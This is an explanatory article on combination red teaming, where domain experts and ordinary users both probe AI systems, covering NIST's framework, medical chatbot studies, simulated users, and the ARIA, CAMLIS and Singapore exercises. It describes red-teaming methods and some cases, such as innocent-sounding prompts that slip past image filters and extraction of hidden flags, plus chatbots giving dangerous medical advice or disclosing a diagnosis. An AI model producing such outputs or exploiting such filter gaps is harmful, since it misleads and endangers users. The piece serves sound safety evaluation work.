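# Red teaming AI systems with both domain experts and ordinary users, and reconciling what they find

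## What is combination red teaming?

Combination red teaming tests an AI system by having both people with professional knowledge of the field where it will operate and ordinary users without that knowledge try to make it fail. The name comes from the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a guide to the risks of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency. Some writers call it a hybrid or mixed exercise.

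An invented example shows why both groups are useful. Before launching a medicines chatbot, a pharmacy chain asks ten pharmacists and two hundred customers to look for bad answers. One pharmacist types that a patient takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and wants ibuprofen for his back. She knows that the two together can cause serious bleeding, but the chatbot doesn't mention the risk. A customer who took paracetamol an hour ago asks if she can also have "one of those cold and flu sachets", and the chatbot says yes. Many of those sachets contain paracetamol, and too much of it damages the liver. The customer doesn't know this, so the error is found only when a pharmacist reads the conversation afterwards.

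The customer worded the question in a way the pharmacists might never have tried, but only the pharmacists could recognise that the answer was dangerous. This example is invented, and few studies have compared the two groups directly, so there is little evidence of how often real testers complement each other in this way.

### Red teaming and field testing

Red teaming means probing a system to make it fail, so that its makers can understand and fix the failures. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the term to the US military, which used it as early as the 1960s when modelling the Soviet Union's behaviour. Computer security adopted the idea, and its red teams look for a system's vulnerabilities by thinking like attackers.

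Red teaming an AI system no longer has to involve an attacker. NIST describes it as a structured exercise to find flaws and vulnerabilities, such as inaccurate, harmful or discriminatory outputs. The wrong answer about the sachet therefore counts, even though the customer meant no harm. People otherwise use the term loosely. Feffer and colleagues examined six exercises, most of them run by AI companies, and 104 research papers, and found no agreement on what red teaming should cover, how to organise it or how to judge its success.

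Field testing also involves ordinary people, but the organisers observe them using the system for ordinary purposes instead of asking them to break it. NIST notes that field tests with large groups can give estimates of how likely a risk is in real use. A red-team exercise can't do that, because its testers are looking for failures. If sixty of two hundred customers get a dangerous answer out of the chatbot during the exercise, that doesn't mean thirty per cent of customers will get one after launch. The pharmacy chain might reasonably use a red team to find possible failures, then run a field test to see which of them people encounter.

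### NIST's four types

In an appendix to its guide, NIST sorts red teaming into four types by who does the testing and says the choice among them depends on the use.

- General public: people who would be expected to use the system, or to deal with its outputs, do the testing. They need no technical knowledge and bring their own experience to the task. Organisers may give them instructions and materials. NIST says that this type can work better with large groups.
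- Expert: specialists do the testing. NIST's examples of their fields are medicine, biotechnology and cybersecurity.
- Combination: specialists and members of the general public both take part.
- Human/AI: a generative AI system does part of the work alongside a human team, which may or may not consist of specialists. NIST says that AI-led testing can cost less than human testers alone, and that humans and AI may be better at bringing out different kinds of harm.

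These types can overlap. If the pharmacy chain also had a language model write five hundred variations on its customers' questions, its exercise would be both combination and human/AI red teaming.

NIST's description of experts includes people who know the subject and people who know the particular context of the testing. Other writers also use "expert" for people skilled at breaking AI systems. A domain expert has professional knowledge of the field in which the system will be used, but may know little about AI. Examples are a pharmacist or doctor for a medicine chatbot and a security engineer for a tool that reviews computer code. A lay tester is an ordinary user whom the organisers chose for experience as a user, not for specialist knowledge. The same person can be either, depending on the system, so a pharmacist who tests a chatbot for tenants' rights is a lay tester.

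### Reasons for mixing the two groups

According to NIST, one practical reason for combination red teaming is that an organisation may struggle to find and recruit specialists who know enough about both the domain and the context of use. For example, a pharmacist may know drug interactions thoroughly but have little idea how a worried parent would word a question about them.

As an example, the agency suggests that experts could modify or verify prompts (the questions or instructions a user types in) written by members of the public. In the pharmacy case, a pharmacist might add a dose and a product name to the customer's question about the sachet, so that the right answer is no longer in doubt. Or she might leave the wording alone and confirm that it describes a situation real patients get into. Either way, pharmacists, who are scarce, spend their time checking and improving questions instead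 of thinking them all up. However, a pharmacist who rewrites the customer's question in clear clinical language may remove the vagueness that produced the bad answer.

NIST adds that mixed approaches may also widen coverage, the share of a system's possible failures that an exercise had a real chance of finding. The claim is plausible, but NIST offers no evidence for it, and evidence would be hard to get. Nobody has a complete list of the ways a chatbot can fail, so nobody can calculate coverage directly. Researchers can only compare what different teams find on the same system.

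The July 2024 wording still seems to be current. In June 2026, NIST's web page for the *AI Risk Management Framework* listed no later version of the generative AI guide. As of August 2026, NIST described its revision of the parent document, *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), as in progress. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House had told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the framework. If NIST carries those changes over to the generative AI guide, they could affect its advice that red teams should be demographically diverse, but they would give NIST no obvious reason to change the four types.

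A stronger argument for mixing the two groups is that each has weaknesses. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, the human teams were either hand-picked experts or crowds recruited through online work platforms or at a live event. Hand-picking brings selection bias, since whoever chooses the experts also influences which risks get attention. For example, a pharmacy chain that recruits only hospital pharmacists will hear a lot about hospital drugs. Crowds have less time, computing power and relevant expertise.

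Crowd testers spent roughly 30 to 50 minutes on a task, and those at the live event could complete only one, while two of the other exercises ran for six or seven months before the model's release. Some experts also received versions of the model without its safety guardrails, while the crowds used the ordinary programming interface. Under time pressure, crowd testers tended to choose areas where harmful outputs were easy to produce, and some returned to the same risk area repeatedly. Failures that take patience to produce may have gone completely untested.

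These six cases are useful evidence about how crowds perform as companies have used them. They are weaker evidence about ordinary users in general, because the people who knew more also had more time and, in some cases, better access. The cases therefore can't show how much of the difference came from knowledge and how much from time. Feffer and colleagues note that none of the six exercises gave a crowd both open-ended instructions and greater resources. They expect such a crowd would explore a wider variety of risks but would need subject experts to evaluate its findings, which would make the exercise a mixed one.

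They write that it is difficult to say what the ideal balance of experts and non-technical participants would be. They suggest a hybrid based on earlier research on crowdsourcing, not because they had seen a mixed red team do better.

Their reasoning and NIST's can lead to different decisions. Suppose a hospital group has forty pharmacists who know its patients and are willing to help with testing. If lay testers are only a substitute for scarce specialists, the group doesn't need them. But if experts have blind spots, forty pharmacists with similar training probably share many of them, and the group still needs patients as testers. Combination red teaming is only a stopgap unless lay testers find things that additional experts would miss.

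Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reality Check* that the usual tests of AI, which score a model on a fixed set of questions, reveal little about what happens when people use it. They argue that public testers can reveal real-world failures and "off-label" uses (ones the maker did not intend) that experts may not anticipate, including failures that appear only in a particular language or culture. For example, someone will ask a medicine chatbot about tablets for a dog, or type a question half in English and half in Polish.

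They also propose "hybrid challenges," in which testers can coordinate or learn from one another's discoveries. Testers would cooperate more closely than in NIST's example, where the public writes and the experts check. After seeing the conversation about the sachet, for example, the pharmacists could try every other product that contains a hidden second dose of an ingredient, and customers could then put those questions in their own words.

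*Reality Check* is a position paper that argues for these claims without testing them, and it reports no comparison of public and expert testers. It also isn't independent support for NIST's view, because three of its authors, Reva Schwartz, Patrick Hall and Shomik Jain, are among the contributors NIST thanks in its 2024 guide.

### Why the results need reconciliation

A mixed exercise produces two sets of reports from people who notice different things and describe them in different words. A finding is anything a tester reports as a failure, even if no one has checked it yet. A flaw is a repeatable failure of the system to behave as intended. Chatbots can give different answers to the same question, so the bad answer the customer got about the sachet is only a finding at first. It becomes a flaw if the chatbot regularly overlooks doubled ingredients.

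Reconciliation, which some practitioners call deconfliction, means turning many findings into one list that the developers can use.

Duplicate reports are the most mechanical problem in reconciling the findings. A pharmacist writes "fails to identify duplicate active ingredient", and a customer writes "said I could have a Lemsip with my painkillers". They have found the same flaw but described it in almost entirely different words. If nobody notices, the flaw appears on the list twice and looks more widespread than it is. A reviewer who merges reports too readily makes the opposite mistake, treating two similar flaws as one and hiding one of them.

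The testers may also disagree on whether an output is a failure at all. Suppose the chatbot responds to a question about sleeping pills by telling the customer to speak to a pharmacist. The customer reports this as useless, but the pharmacist thinks it is exactly right. Feffer and colleagues use the term "dissentive risk" for a risk whose definition and level of threat people may dispute, such as hate speech. They contrast it with risks that they think nobody would dispute, such as a model giving away private information. Of the 104 papers in their survey, 69 dealt only with the disputed kind and 19 only with the undisputed kind. They acknowledge that this division is a simplification, and they were not comparing experts with lay people. Still, their survey suggests that people can reasonably disagree about much of what red teams look for, even when nobody has deliberately recruited two groups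 with different backgrounds.

People who agree that something is a flaw may still disagree about how serious it is. A pharmacist would put the missing warning about warfarin at the top of the list and might not bother to report a brusque reply to a question about antidepressants. But the customer who received that reply may have decided never to ask about her medication again. Developers have limited time and usually start at the top of the list, so the ranking determines what they fix before launch.

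These questions are settled by adjudication, in which a reviewer or panel decides whether to accept a finding as a flaw and how serious it is. In larger exercises, annotators may do much of the groundwork. They are trained to label the recorded conversations against written criteria after the testing is over. Two annotators can interpret the same criterion differently, so organisers put them through calibration, a round of training and discussion that teaches them to apply the criteria in the same way.

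In its appendix on the four types of red teaming, NIST advises organisations to analyse the results further before using them in decisions about governance, policy or risk, but it does not describe that analysis. The only task it gives the experts in a mixed exercise is to modify or verify the prompts that the public writes for the chatbot. Whoever runs the exercise must decide how the pharmacists and the customers should agree on one list of findings from the chatbot's answers.

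## What does each group find that the other misses?

To find a failure in an AI system, someone has to provoke a bad answer, someone has to recognise that it is bad, and someone has to judge how much harm it could do. These can be different people. In the pharmacy example, the customer provoked the error about the cold and flu sachet and a pharmacist recognised it.

Researchers have known about this split for some time. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), crowdworkers (people paid to do small tasks online) attacked an AI assistant. Evaluating the results of some attacks required specialist knowledge, which the researchers weren't sure the crowdworkers had. The researchers suggested letting crowdworkers flag attacks for a specialist to evaluate. That would help only when testers suspect they lack the necessary knowledge, and the customer with the sachet had no such suspicion.

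Most of the useful evidence on what each group can do comes from medicine, so it may not apply to law or computer security.

### What clinicians find

Chang, Farah and colleagues (2025), in *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, brought together 80 clinicians, students, engineers and other technical professionals. Each table had at least one physician and one computer scientist or engineer. The organisers asked for difficult prompts based on realistic clinical work and ruled out commands nobody would use in real care, such as telling the chatbot it is a racist doctor.

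The researchers ran the resulting 376 prompts through three versions of ChatGPT from late 2023, and later through GPT-4o, which OpenAI released after the event. The teams graded the answers first. Six medical students then checked all 1,504, with two reviewing each answer and a third breaking ties. They classed 303 answers (20.1 per cent) as inappropriate. Of these, 156 contained factual errors, 101 showed bias, 71 could have harmed a patient who followed them, and 31 breached privacy. Some answers fell into more than one category.

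The prompts were deliberately hard, so the one-in-five rate doesn't apply to ordinary use. Even so, 198 of the 376 prompts got appropriate answers from all four versions, so medical knowledge evidently doesn't guarantee that a tester can provoke a failure.

*Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes an August 2024 workshop that worked in a similar way. Its 46 participants, 18 of whom had a clinical background, split into 12 groups and spent about two hours testing four models. A clinician in each group described their workflow, and the group looked for places where a language model might fit in. The groups then asked the models questions that a well-meaning clinician would ask, and reported any answer that could cause harm.

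They reported 32 such prompts. Misread images and invented facts were the most common problems, with six prompts each. Five prompts led to errors of medical knowledge, and another five to "anchoring", where a model fixes on a misleading detail in the question. One anchoring prompt told GPT-4o that it was a joint replacement surgeon and described a 79-year-old woman with knee pain and pain shooting down the back of her leg. GPT-4o recommended a total knee replacement. According to the workshop, she probably had sciatica or another condition for which a new knee would be the wrong treatment.

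These teams combined clinicians with technical people, but neither exercise set out to include patients, so the teams were not mixed in NIST's sense. Chang and colleagues observed that the medical participants introduced realistic and ethically difficult cases, while the technical ones knew how to word prompts that pushed the model to its limits. This is the organisers' impression, as they didn't count how many failures each group produced.

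### Errors a patient could not have caught

Neither study showed the bad answers to patients, but we can still ask, using the published examples, what a reader would have needed to know to spot each error.

Some errors clearly took medical training to spot. One tester asked ChatGPT whether a woman with chest pain could be having a STEMI, a serious type of heart attack, if her heart tracing lacked the usual sign of one. It answered no. A reviewer pointed out that the sign can take hours to appear, so a clear first tracing doesn't rule out the heart attack. A patient would have had no reason to doubt the answer and might have been relieved by it.

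Catching other errors took patience more than training. A tester asked the model for advice on counselling a patient with bone disease about his pain, and for three scientific references. The model cited three real papers, but none supported the advice, and one compared treatments for depression. Anyone who looked up that paper could have seen the mismatch. But few patients would look it up, and Chang and colleagues report that even their reviewers found inappropriate answers subtle and slow to verify.

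A few errors took no expertise to spot. When a tester gave 1 September as the first day of a pregnant girl's last period, GPT-3.5 calculated a due date of 30 November. In the 2024 workshop, someone asked Llama 3 about metamorphopsia (distorted vision) but misspelled it as "metamorphosia". The model explained how caterpillars become butterflies, which a patient with an eye disease would have immediately recognised as useless.

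Some racial bias is visible only when two answers are compared. When Chang and colleagues' testers changed only the patient's race in a prompt about a fall, the plan for a White patient included pain management and the plan for a Black patient didn't. A patient sees only her own answer, so she can't make that comparison, and neither can a doctor who reads a single conversation. The testers found the bias by running both versions of the prompt, which an ordinary user could also do if the organisers asked her to.

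The case for using experts is strongest for answers that are fluent and plausible but wrong on a point of professional knowledge. It's weaker for other errors, and neither study reports what share of its errors falls into each category.

The specific errors also go out of date quickly. Balazadeh and colleagues repeated the workshop's prompts two to four months later. Summed across the four models, their results show that the same prompt produced the same problem in the same model in 27 of 37 attempts. The kinds of error are therefore more useful for planning an exercise than the individual prompts, and the failure rates of models from 2023 and 2024 are weak evidence of today's rates.

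### What ordinary users bring out

Clinicians in these workshops asked questions as clinicians. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues studied what happens when ordinary users ask. In autumn 2024 they recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each person up to two of ten medical scenarios to approach as if they were their own. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema.

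Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors had separately listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, who could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted website.

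The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and later had a language model play the patient. The results were very different:

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patient using a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real person using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

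The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with chatbots. The two groups did about equally well at choosing what to do.

In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 per cent of conversations, well below their rate when given the whole scenario, partly because people left things out. The researchers read 30 conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's opening message gave only some of the necessary information, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. The participants had the full scenario in writing but didn't know which parts mattered.

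Participants also struggled to tell which of the models' suggestions were correct. The models suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and 34.0 per cent of these were correct. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 38.7 per cent were correct, hardly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. One participant explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

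Ordinary users were good at provoking failures but poor at recognising them. The researchers could identify the failures because seven doctors had worked out the answers beforehand.

In the clearest example, two participants sent a chatbot very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. The chatbot correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room. The second participant couldn't have known that slightly different wording would have produced the correct advice. A doctor testing the chatbot might also have missed the problem if her own wording happened to get the right answer.

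Some participants did steer the conversation away from a mistake, and one seems to have deliberately held back a symptom to check the model's suggestions against it later.

This study has several limitations. It was closer to field testing than to red teaming, but it used invented illnesses, and a person with a real headache might describe it better or worse. The conditions were common, and the models were from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests but think it unclear whether real users would benefit. The basic difficulty is that people don't know what to mention, and a better model can only overcome that by asking the right questions.

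To some extent, clinicians already provoke these failures by pretending to be patients. In one of Chang and colleagues' examples, the tester plays the child of an 89-year-old man with lung cancer who has asked not to be resuscitated. The child wants the decision reversed and threatens to sue. ChatGPT, playing the doctor, agreed to suspend the order for the night. The case reads like one that someone has met on a hospital ward, but whoever wrote it knew which request was dangerous, and a real patient lacks that knowledge. It's hard to leave out a crucial symptom by accident when you know it's crucial. This seems to me the best argument for lay testers, but no one appears to have measured how well clinicians imitate their patients.

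Outside medicine, lay testers can often recognise the harmful outputs they provoke. *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024) was a public competition to find prompts that look safe but make an image generator produce an unsafe picture. Participants used prompts that mentioned items such as red wine, tomato juice, red paint and jam, which can all look like blood in a picture. A filter that searches for violent words won't block these items, but testers don't need a qualification to see that the resulting picture is gruesome.

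The competition was open to anyone, so some entrants may have been specialists, and they were looking for such prompts rather than finding them by accident. The competition shows that an open call can collect failures caused by innocent wording, but it doesn't show that ordinary users run into them often. Researchers have since tried to automate the search. In *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (2026), one AI agent judges each picture and another uses the feedback to rewrite the prompt.

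### Judging the consequences

Clinicians are obviously better placed to judge physical harm. Chang and colleagues' categories separate merely wrong answers from ones that would hurt a patient who followed them, and the standard for both was what a health professional would recommend. Lay people seem less reliable here. Bean and colleagues' participants tended to underestimate how urgent their scenario was, with or without a chatbot. They were judging an illness rather than a chatbot's mistake, but someone who thinks a dangerous headache can wait is unlikely to object to advice to lie down.

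A user's satisfaction is a poor sign that an answer was safe. In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026), an automated test of chatbots as therapists, Character.AI received high patient-reported scores but had high rates of adverse outcomes. The patients were apparently simulated, so the result needs to be confirmed with people. One clinician who reviewed it found it familiar, recalling that early in their career clients had liked them but done badly.

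Experts don't always agree on consequences, though. Participants at Chang and colleagues' event differed on what counted as inappropriate, which is partly why the organisers added independent reviewers. OpenAI acknowledged in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that its selection of expert red teamers had probably influenced how they interpreted particular risks.

Patients may be better judges of some harms than doctors. One tester asked ChatGPT for a letter, to be left in the lobby of a man's workplace, telling him he had brain cancer, and ChatGPT wrote it. A doctor can recognize that this breaks privacy rules, but the man could explain what it would mean for his colleagues to find out before he did.

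### Can simulated users replace lay testers?

Real people are slow and expensive to recruit, so a red team might have a language model play the ordinary user instead. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* tested this with the same ten scenarios. In 300 conversations, one model acted as the patient and consulted another.

As the table above shows, the simulated patients did much better than real ones, and their results were far more uniform. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did.

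The simulation also failed to show which scenarios cause people trouble. If it had, it could still have been useful despite being too optimistic by a steady amount. The researchers checked whether simulated patients' scores on each scenario predicted real people's scores. A slope of one would mean that a ten-point difference between two scenarios in the simulation went with a ten-point difference among people. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for choosing a course of action. They were zero or slightly negative for naming conditions, so the simulation gave no indication of which scenarios people would find hard on that task.

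One likely explanation is that a language model playing a patient still has its medical knowledge, which can lead it to mention the stiff neck as a relevant symptom.

Those simulations used older models, but newer ones have a related weakness. *Large Language Models’ Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared how four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and 99 members of the public answered questions about the summaries patients receive when they leave hospital. The models chose "I don't know" less often than people did. On factual questions, all four matched people with more education better than people with less. A red-teaming exercise that relied on them would therefore underrepresent the patients most likely to misunderstand.

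Studies of customer-service agents also found that simulated users differ from real ones, but they disagree on whether simulation always makes agents look better than they are. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found the simulators too cooperative, too alike and too generous in their feedback, which made agents look more successful than they were with people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), which included participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, found that simulated users made agents look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too bad on hard ones. The simulated users were the poorest substitute for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, and they exposed different failures than real users did.

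That last result leaves simulated users with a limited role. A failure they provoke is worth checking, because it may be real. But if they find nothing, the organisers have learned little about how the system will behave with real people. A pharmacy chain could sensibly use simulated users to produce extra versions of its customers' questions, but not to replace customers in the testing.

### The missing comparison

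The obvious way to find out what each group misses is to give experts and ordinary users the same system and the same task, and compare their findings. Searches found no study that did this, though one may exist.

Without it, the only studies to compare differ in almost everything. The clinicians chose their own questions and were looking for failures, while the Oxford participants received a scenario and were looking for help. GPT-4o was the only model that all three studies tested. The clinicians' results are counts of bad answers, while the Oxford results are mostly counts of bad decisions by people, so comparing the 20 per cent from one study with the 34 per cent from the other would not show that either group is better at testing.

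The studies can show that certain failures exist and what it took to see them. Doctors and medical students recognised errors that a patient would very probably have believed. Members of the public left out information that a doctor would probably have included, which made the models' answers worse. These observations support involving both groups somewhere in the process.

None of this can show how much the groups' findings overlap. Ten more pharmacists might have thought of the sachet. Patients might have caught the mistake about the heart attack if they had been told to be suspicious and given an hour and a medical website. If so, a mixed exercise would offer less than it appears to.

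A fair test would need at least three teams of equal size with the same time and instructions: one of experts, one of lay testers and one of both. Reviewers would read every conversation, including those in which the tester reported nothing, without knowing which team had produced it. This would separate the failures each team provoked from the ones it recognised. The researchers would also have to repeat each prompt several times, because a failure that only one team found might otherwise be due to chance. In Balazadeh and colleagues' workshop, about a quarter of the problems did not reappear in the same model, either by chance or because the model had changed.

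### Are "expert" and "lay" the right categories?

A good objection to dividing testers into experts and ordinary users is that calling someone a lay tester suggests she has only ignorance to contribute. A woman who has had type 1 diabetes for thirty years might be given that label, but she may know more about how low blood sugar feels at three in the morning than the doctor who treats her.

In *AI Chatbots for Mental Health*, Yoo, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot called Zenny on GPT-4o and interviewed 17 people with experience of depression as they used it for situations in managing the illness. The participants cared about getting information and handling crises, as a psychiatrist would, but they also valued emotional support, privacy and answers that fitted them personally. A clinician checking for accuracy might approve a medically correct answer that fails on those last three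 points. The study used interviews to explore values and harms, so it doesn't show that these participants would find more failures than clinicians.

This kind of knowledge is easily lost. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) note in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* that harms people know from their own lives, such as being misgendered, rarely become formal categories in red teaming. If the reporting form has no category for a harm, a tester who recognises it may have nowhere to record it.

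"Expert" is an equally broad category. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) suggests that technical teams look for weaknesses in the model, policy experts look for conflicts with regulation, and domain specialists assess what would happen in the real world. Even within medicine, an eye doctor would recognise "metamorphosia" but might have no view on the knee replacement. Balazadeh and colleagues list the absence of many specialties as a limitation of their workshop.

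The objection is right about individuals, but the distinction still helps with recruitment. Someone who has lived with depression for ten years knows the vocabulary and what to mention. Like a doctor, she may be a poor guide to what a person types on their first bad night. An exercise that recruits only experienced patients would miss the beginners, who revealed most of the problems in the Oxford study.

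It makes sense to keep the labels "domain expert" and "ordinary user" for deciding whom to invite, and to ask each tester what they know about the particular subject. A woman with diabetes can help judge answers about low blood sugar, but she is a lay tester on warfarin, so a pharmacist should review those answers.

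## How is a mixed exercise organised?

Organisers of a mixed exercise have to decide who writes the prompts, who judges the outputs, and whether and when the experts and ordinary users meet. The table shows five ways of combining these choices, again using the pharmacy chain's medicines chatbot as the example.

| Arrangement | Who writes prompts | Who judges outputs | When the groups meet |
|---|---|---|---|
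| Public writes, experts verify | Customers | Pharmacists | After the customers finish, if at all |
| Parallel testing | Pharmacists and customers, separately | One panel | After testing |
| Open qualifier | Anyone who enters, then the top scorers | Assessors | In the second round, if both groups get through |
| Expert scenarios | Customers, within situations pharmacists wrote | Trained annotators | They needn't meet |
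| Mixed teams | Pharmacists and customers together | The team, then a reviewer | Throughout |

No study seems to have compared these arrangements on the same system, so the choice has to be based on reasoning and a few published cases.

Having the public write the prompts and the experts check the answers takes the least expert time. But the pharmacists never try their own questions, so the chatbot's failure to warn about combining warfarin and ibuprofen would go unnoticed unless a customer happened to ask about both. NIST's example is close to this arrangement, although its experts check the prompts rather than the answers.

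Parallel testing takes more work because the panel receives many duplicates, but it lets the panel see which failures both groups found and which only one found. That makes it the best choice for an organisation that wants to know whether inviting the second group was worth it.

Mixed teams can immediately follow up a discovery such as the cold and flu sachet. But the customer then knows about the doubled paracetamol and can't ask an innocent question about it again. It would be sensible to let customers test alone first and put them in teams with pharmacists afterwards.

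Large public exercises have already used the open qualifier and the expert scenarios. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three of them and argues that governments should run more. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that ran the exercises, so it is not an independent evaluation.

### ARIA: an open exercise with set scenarios

ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) is a NIST programme for testing AI applications. *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) sets out three scenarios for its pilot. One application would discuss television series without giving away later episodes, another would plan meals around people's diets and allergies, and a third would plan trips. For each scenario, NIST wrote "test packets" that defined acceptable and unacceptable behaviour.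 Testers would submit their attacks with the strategy they had used, and trained assessors would decide which attacks had succeeded.

In the television scenario, spoilers stood in for dangerous information, such as details about biological materials, that an application should keep from its users. Anyone who knows the series can recognise a spoiler, and nobody has to handle anything dangerous. However, an application that withholds spoilers may not withhold dangerous biological information equally well. The pharmacy chain couldn't use a stand-in like this because it needs to test the medical content itself.

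NIST ran the online exercise in September and October 2024 with Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises public evaluations of AI. According to Kennedy and colleagues, 457 people enrolled and tested three language models. Any US resident aged 18 or over could enter, but the organisers also invited groups such as AI researchers, security professionals, data scientists, lawyers, software engineers and regulators. These professions have no special knowledge of food allergies and aren't a typical sample of people who plan meals. Open entry doesn't guarantee ordinary users either, because people who volunteer to attack a chatbot probably know more about AI than most.

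The organisers made the task easier for newcomers. Under the draft plan, testers of the meal planner would corrupt its training data, which few members of the public could do. In NIST's *ARIA Red Teamer Orientation*, the slides for testers, the task is to request recipes containing ingredients the user has said they can't eat. Some of the suggested strategies still have technical names, such as "confidentiality attacks" and "logic overloading".

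### CAMLIS: a team selected by score

According to Axios' *Government-backed program recruiting a team to stress-test AI* (2024), the online exercise was also a qualifying round for a second exercise at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and information security in Arlington, Virginia.

Kennedy and colleagues report that the organisers chose the team from the 30 highest scorers and divided it in two. Four companies or other owners had submitted office software for testing, and its functions included making video from text and answering questions about documents. The testers tried to produce failures in six categories of risk. They also assessed how useful NIST's guide to generative AI was as a framework for the testing, so they could criticise the categories as well as look for failures in them.

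Kennedy and colleagues say this selection produced a team with a broad range of backgrounds, cultures and disciplines. That may be true, but people from many backgrounds can all be good at breaking chatbots. The ARIA orientation measured the number and types of vulnerabilities found, the share of attacks that succeeded and the number of turns they took. Selecting on these measures favours people who attack systems efficiently. The customer who asked about the sachet would have scored zero, because she wasn't trying to attack anything and didn't know she had found a failure.

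A qualifier is therefore good for finding hidden technical talent but not ordinary users. An organisation that wants both could reserve places in the second round for people chosen for their experience, whatever their score.

Outsiders can't judge how well the CAMLIS team did, because the full results are unpublished. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that around 40 researchers attended and found 139 new ways to break the systems. This account is second-hand, and without the team's report outsiders can't check how the organisers counted or whether some of the 139 were duplicates. In the blog post *unofficial publication* (2025), one participant confirms that the report never appeared and hints that the change of US administration in January 2025 was the reason. The post also mentions that WIRED covered the work in August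 2025. Kennedy and colleagues describe the event's design but give no findings.

### Singapore: experts who set the scope and tested

In November and December 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, ran an exercise with Humane Intelligence to find cultural bias in four language models. Domain experts helped design it and then did the first round of testing.

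IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes 54 experts from nine countries, in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies. Their affiliations suggest that some also knew a good deal about AI. University of Tokyo (2024) lists the affiliations of Japan's six participants, which included a research centre for language models, Japan's AI Safety Institute and the Japan Deep Learning Association.

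About two weeks before the event, the experts met in online workshops. The organisers asked each expert for at least ten examples of bias, in English and their regional language, and then had them vote on which categories mattered most in their country. The Indian participants put caste first, although it wasn't on the organisers' starting list. The Vietnamese participants pointed out that age prejudice in their country tends to be directed at the young. Organisers working only from the starting list, which drew on a US test, could easily have missed both.

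On the day, testers flagged outputs they considered biased and wrote down why. Annotators then accepted or rejected them. A second round followed online in December.

| | In person | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 54 | 308 |
| Countries | 9 | 7 |
| Time available | Half a day | 12 days |
| Outputs flagged | 2,209 | 3,104 |
| Outputs accepted | 1,335 (60%) | 1,887 (61%) |

In its summary, IMDA calls the online group only "participants", so they can't be treated as a sample of ordinary users. The countries and languages also differed between the two groups. The almost identical acceptance rates are therefore weak evidence that a larger group can do as well as a small panel of experts.

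Each in-person tester produced about 30 accepted outputs, compared with about six per online participant. (The figure of 30 is IMDA's, and it fits the total if nine of the 54 were annotators.) Expertise may explain some of the gap, but the in-person testers in Singapore had also set aside half a day, while the online participants logged in when they liked.

Annotators accepted 67.2 per cent of flagged outputs in regional languages and 49.2 per cent in English. IMDA takes this as a sign that the models' safeguards are weaker in regional languages, but warns that testers' language skills and other factors affected the result. IMDA-affiliated staff scored the English outputs, and each country had its own annotator for the regional language, so some of the gap could also come from differences in how strictly they scored.

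For the next edition, the agency changed how it judged success. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports that over 80 participants from 14 countries tried to extract protected data from simulated applications. A tester succeeded by obtaining a hidden piece of text, called a flag. Checking for a flag needs far less judgement than deciding whether an answer is biased, but it only works when the failure can be defined as revealing a secret, which excludes failures such as a chatbot's answer that omits any mention of bleeding.

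### Scope, recruitment and access

The organisers first need to write down what will count as a failure. In the ARIA plan, the television application could fail by revealing what happens in a later episode or by refusing to discuss an earlier one. The pharmacy chain needs to make a similar decision about its chatbot. If telling a customer to see a pharmacist can be a failure, the organisers should say when, because otherwise customers will report every such referral and pharmacists will report none.

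Recruitment comes next. Singapore's organisers found their experts through partner institutes, which is quick but tends to bring in researchers. In *Red Teaming for Trust*, Kundu, Tan and colleagues describe the participants as representing academic and research institutions. The pharmacy chain could recruit customers at the counter, including people who rarely use chatbots and would not answer an advertisement for AI testers. A customer who used to be a nurse is still useful, but the organisers need to know about the nursing background when they compare the two groups.

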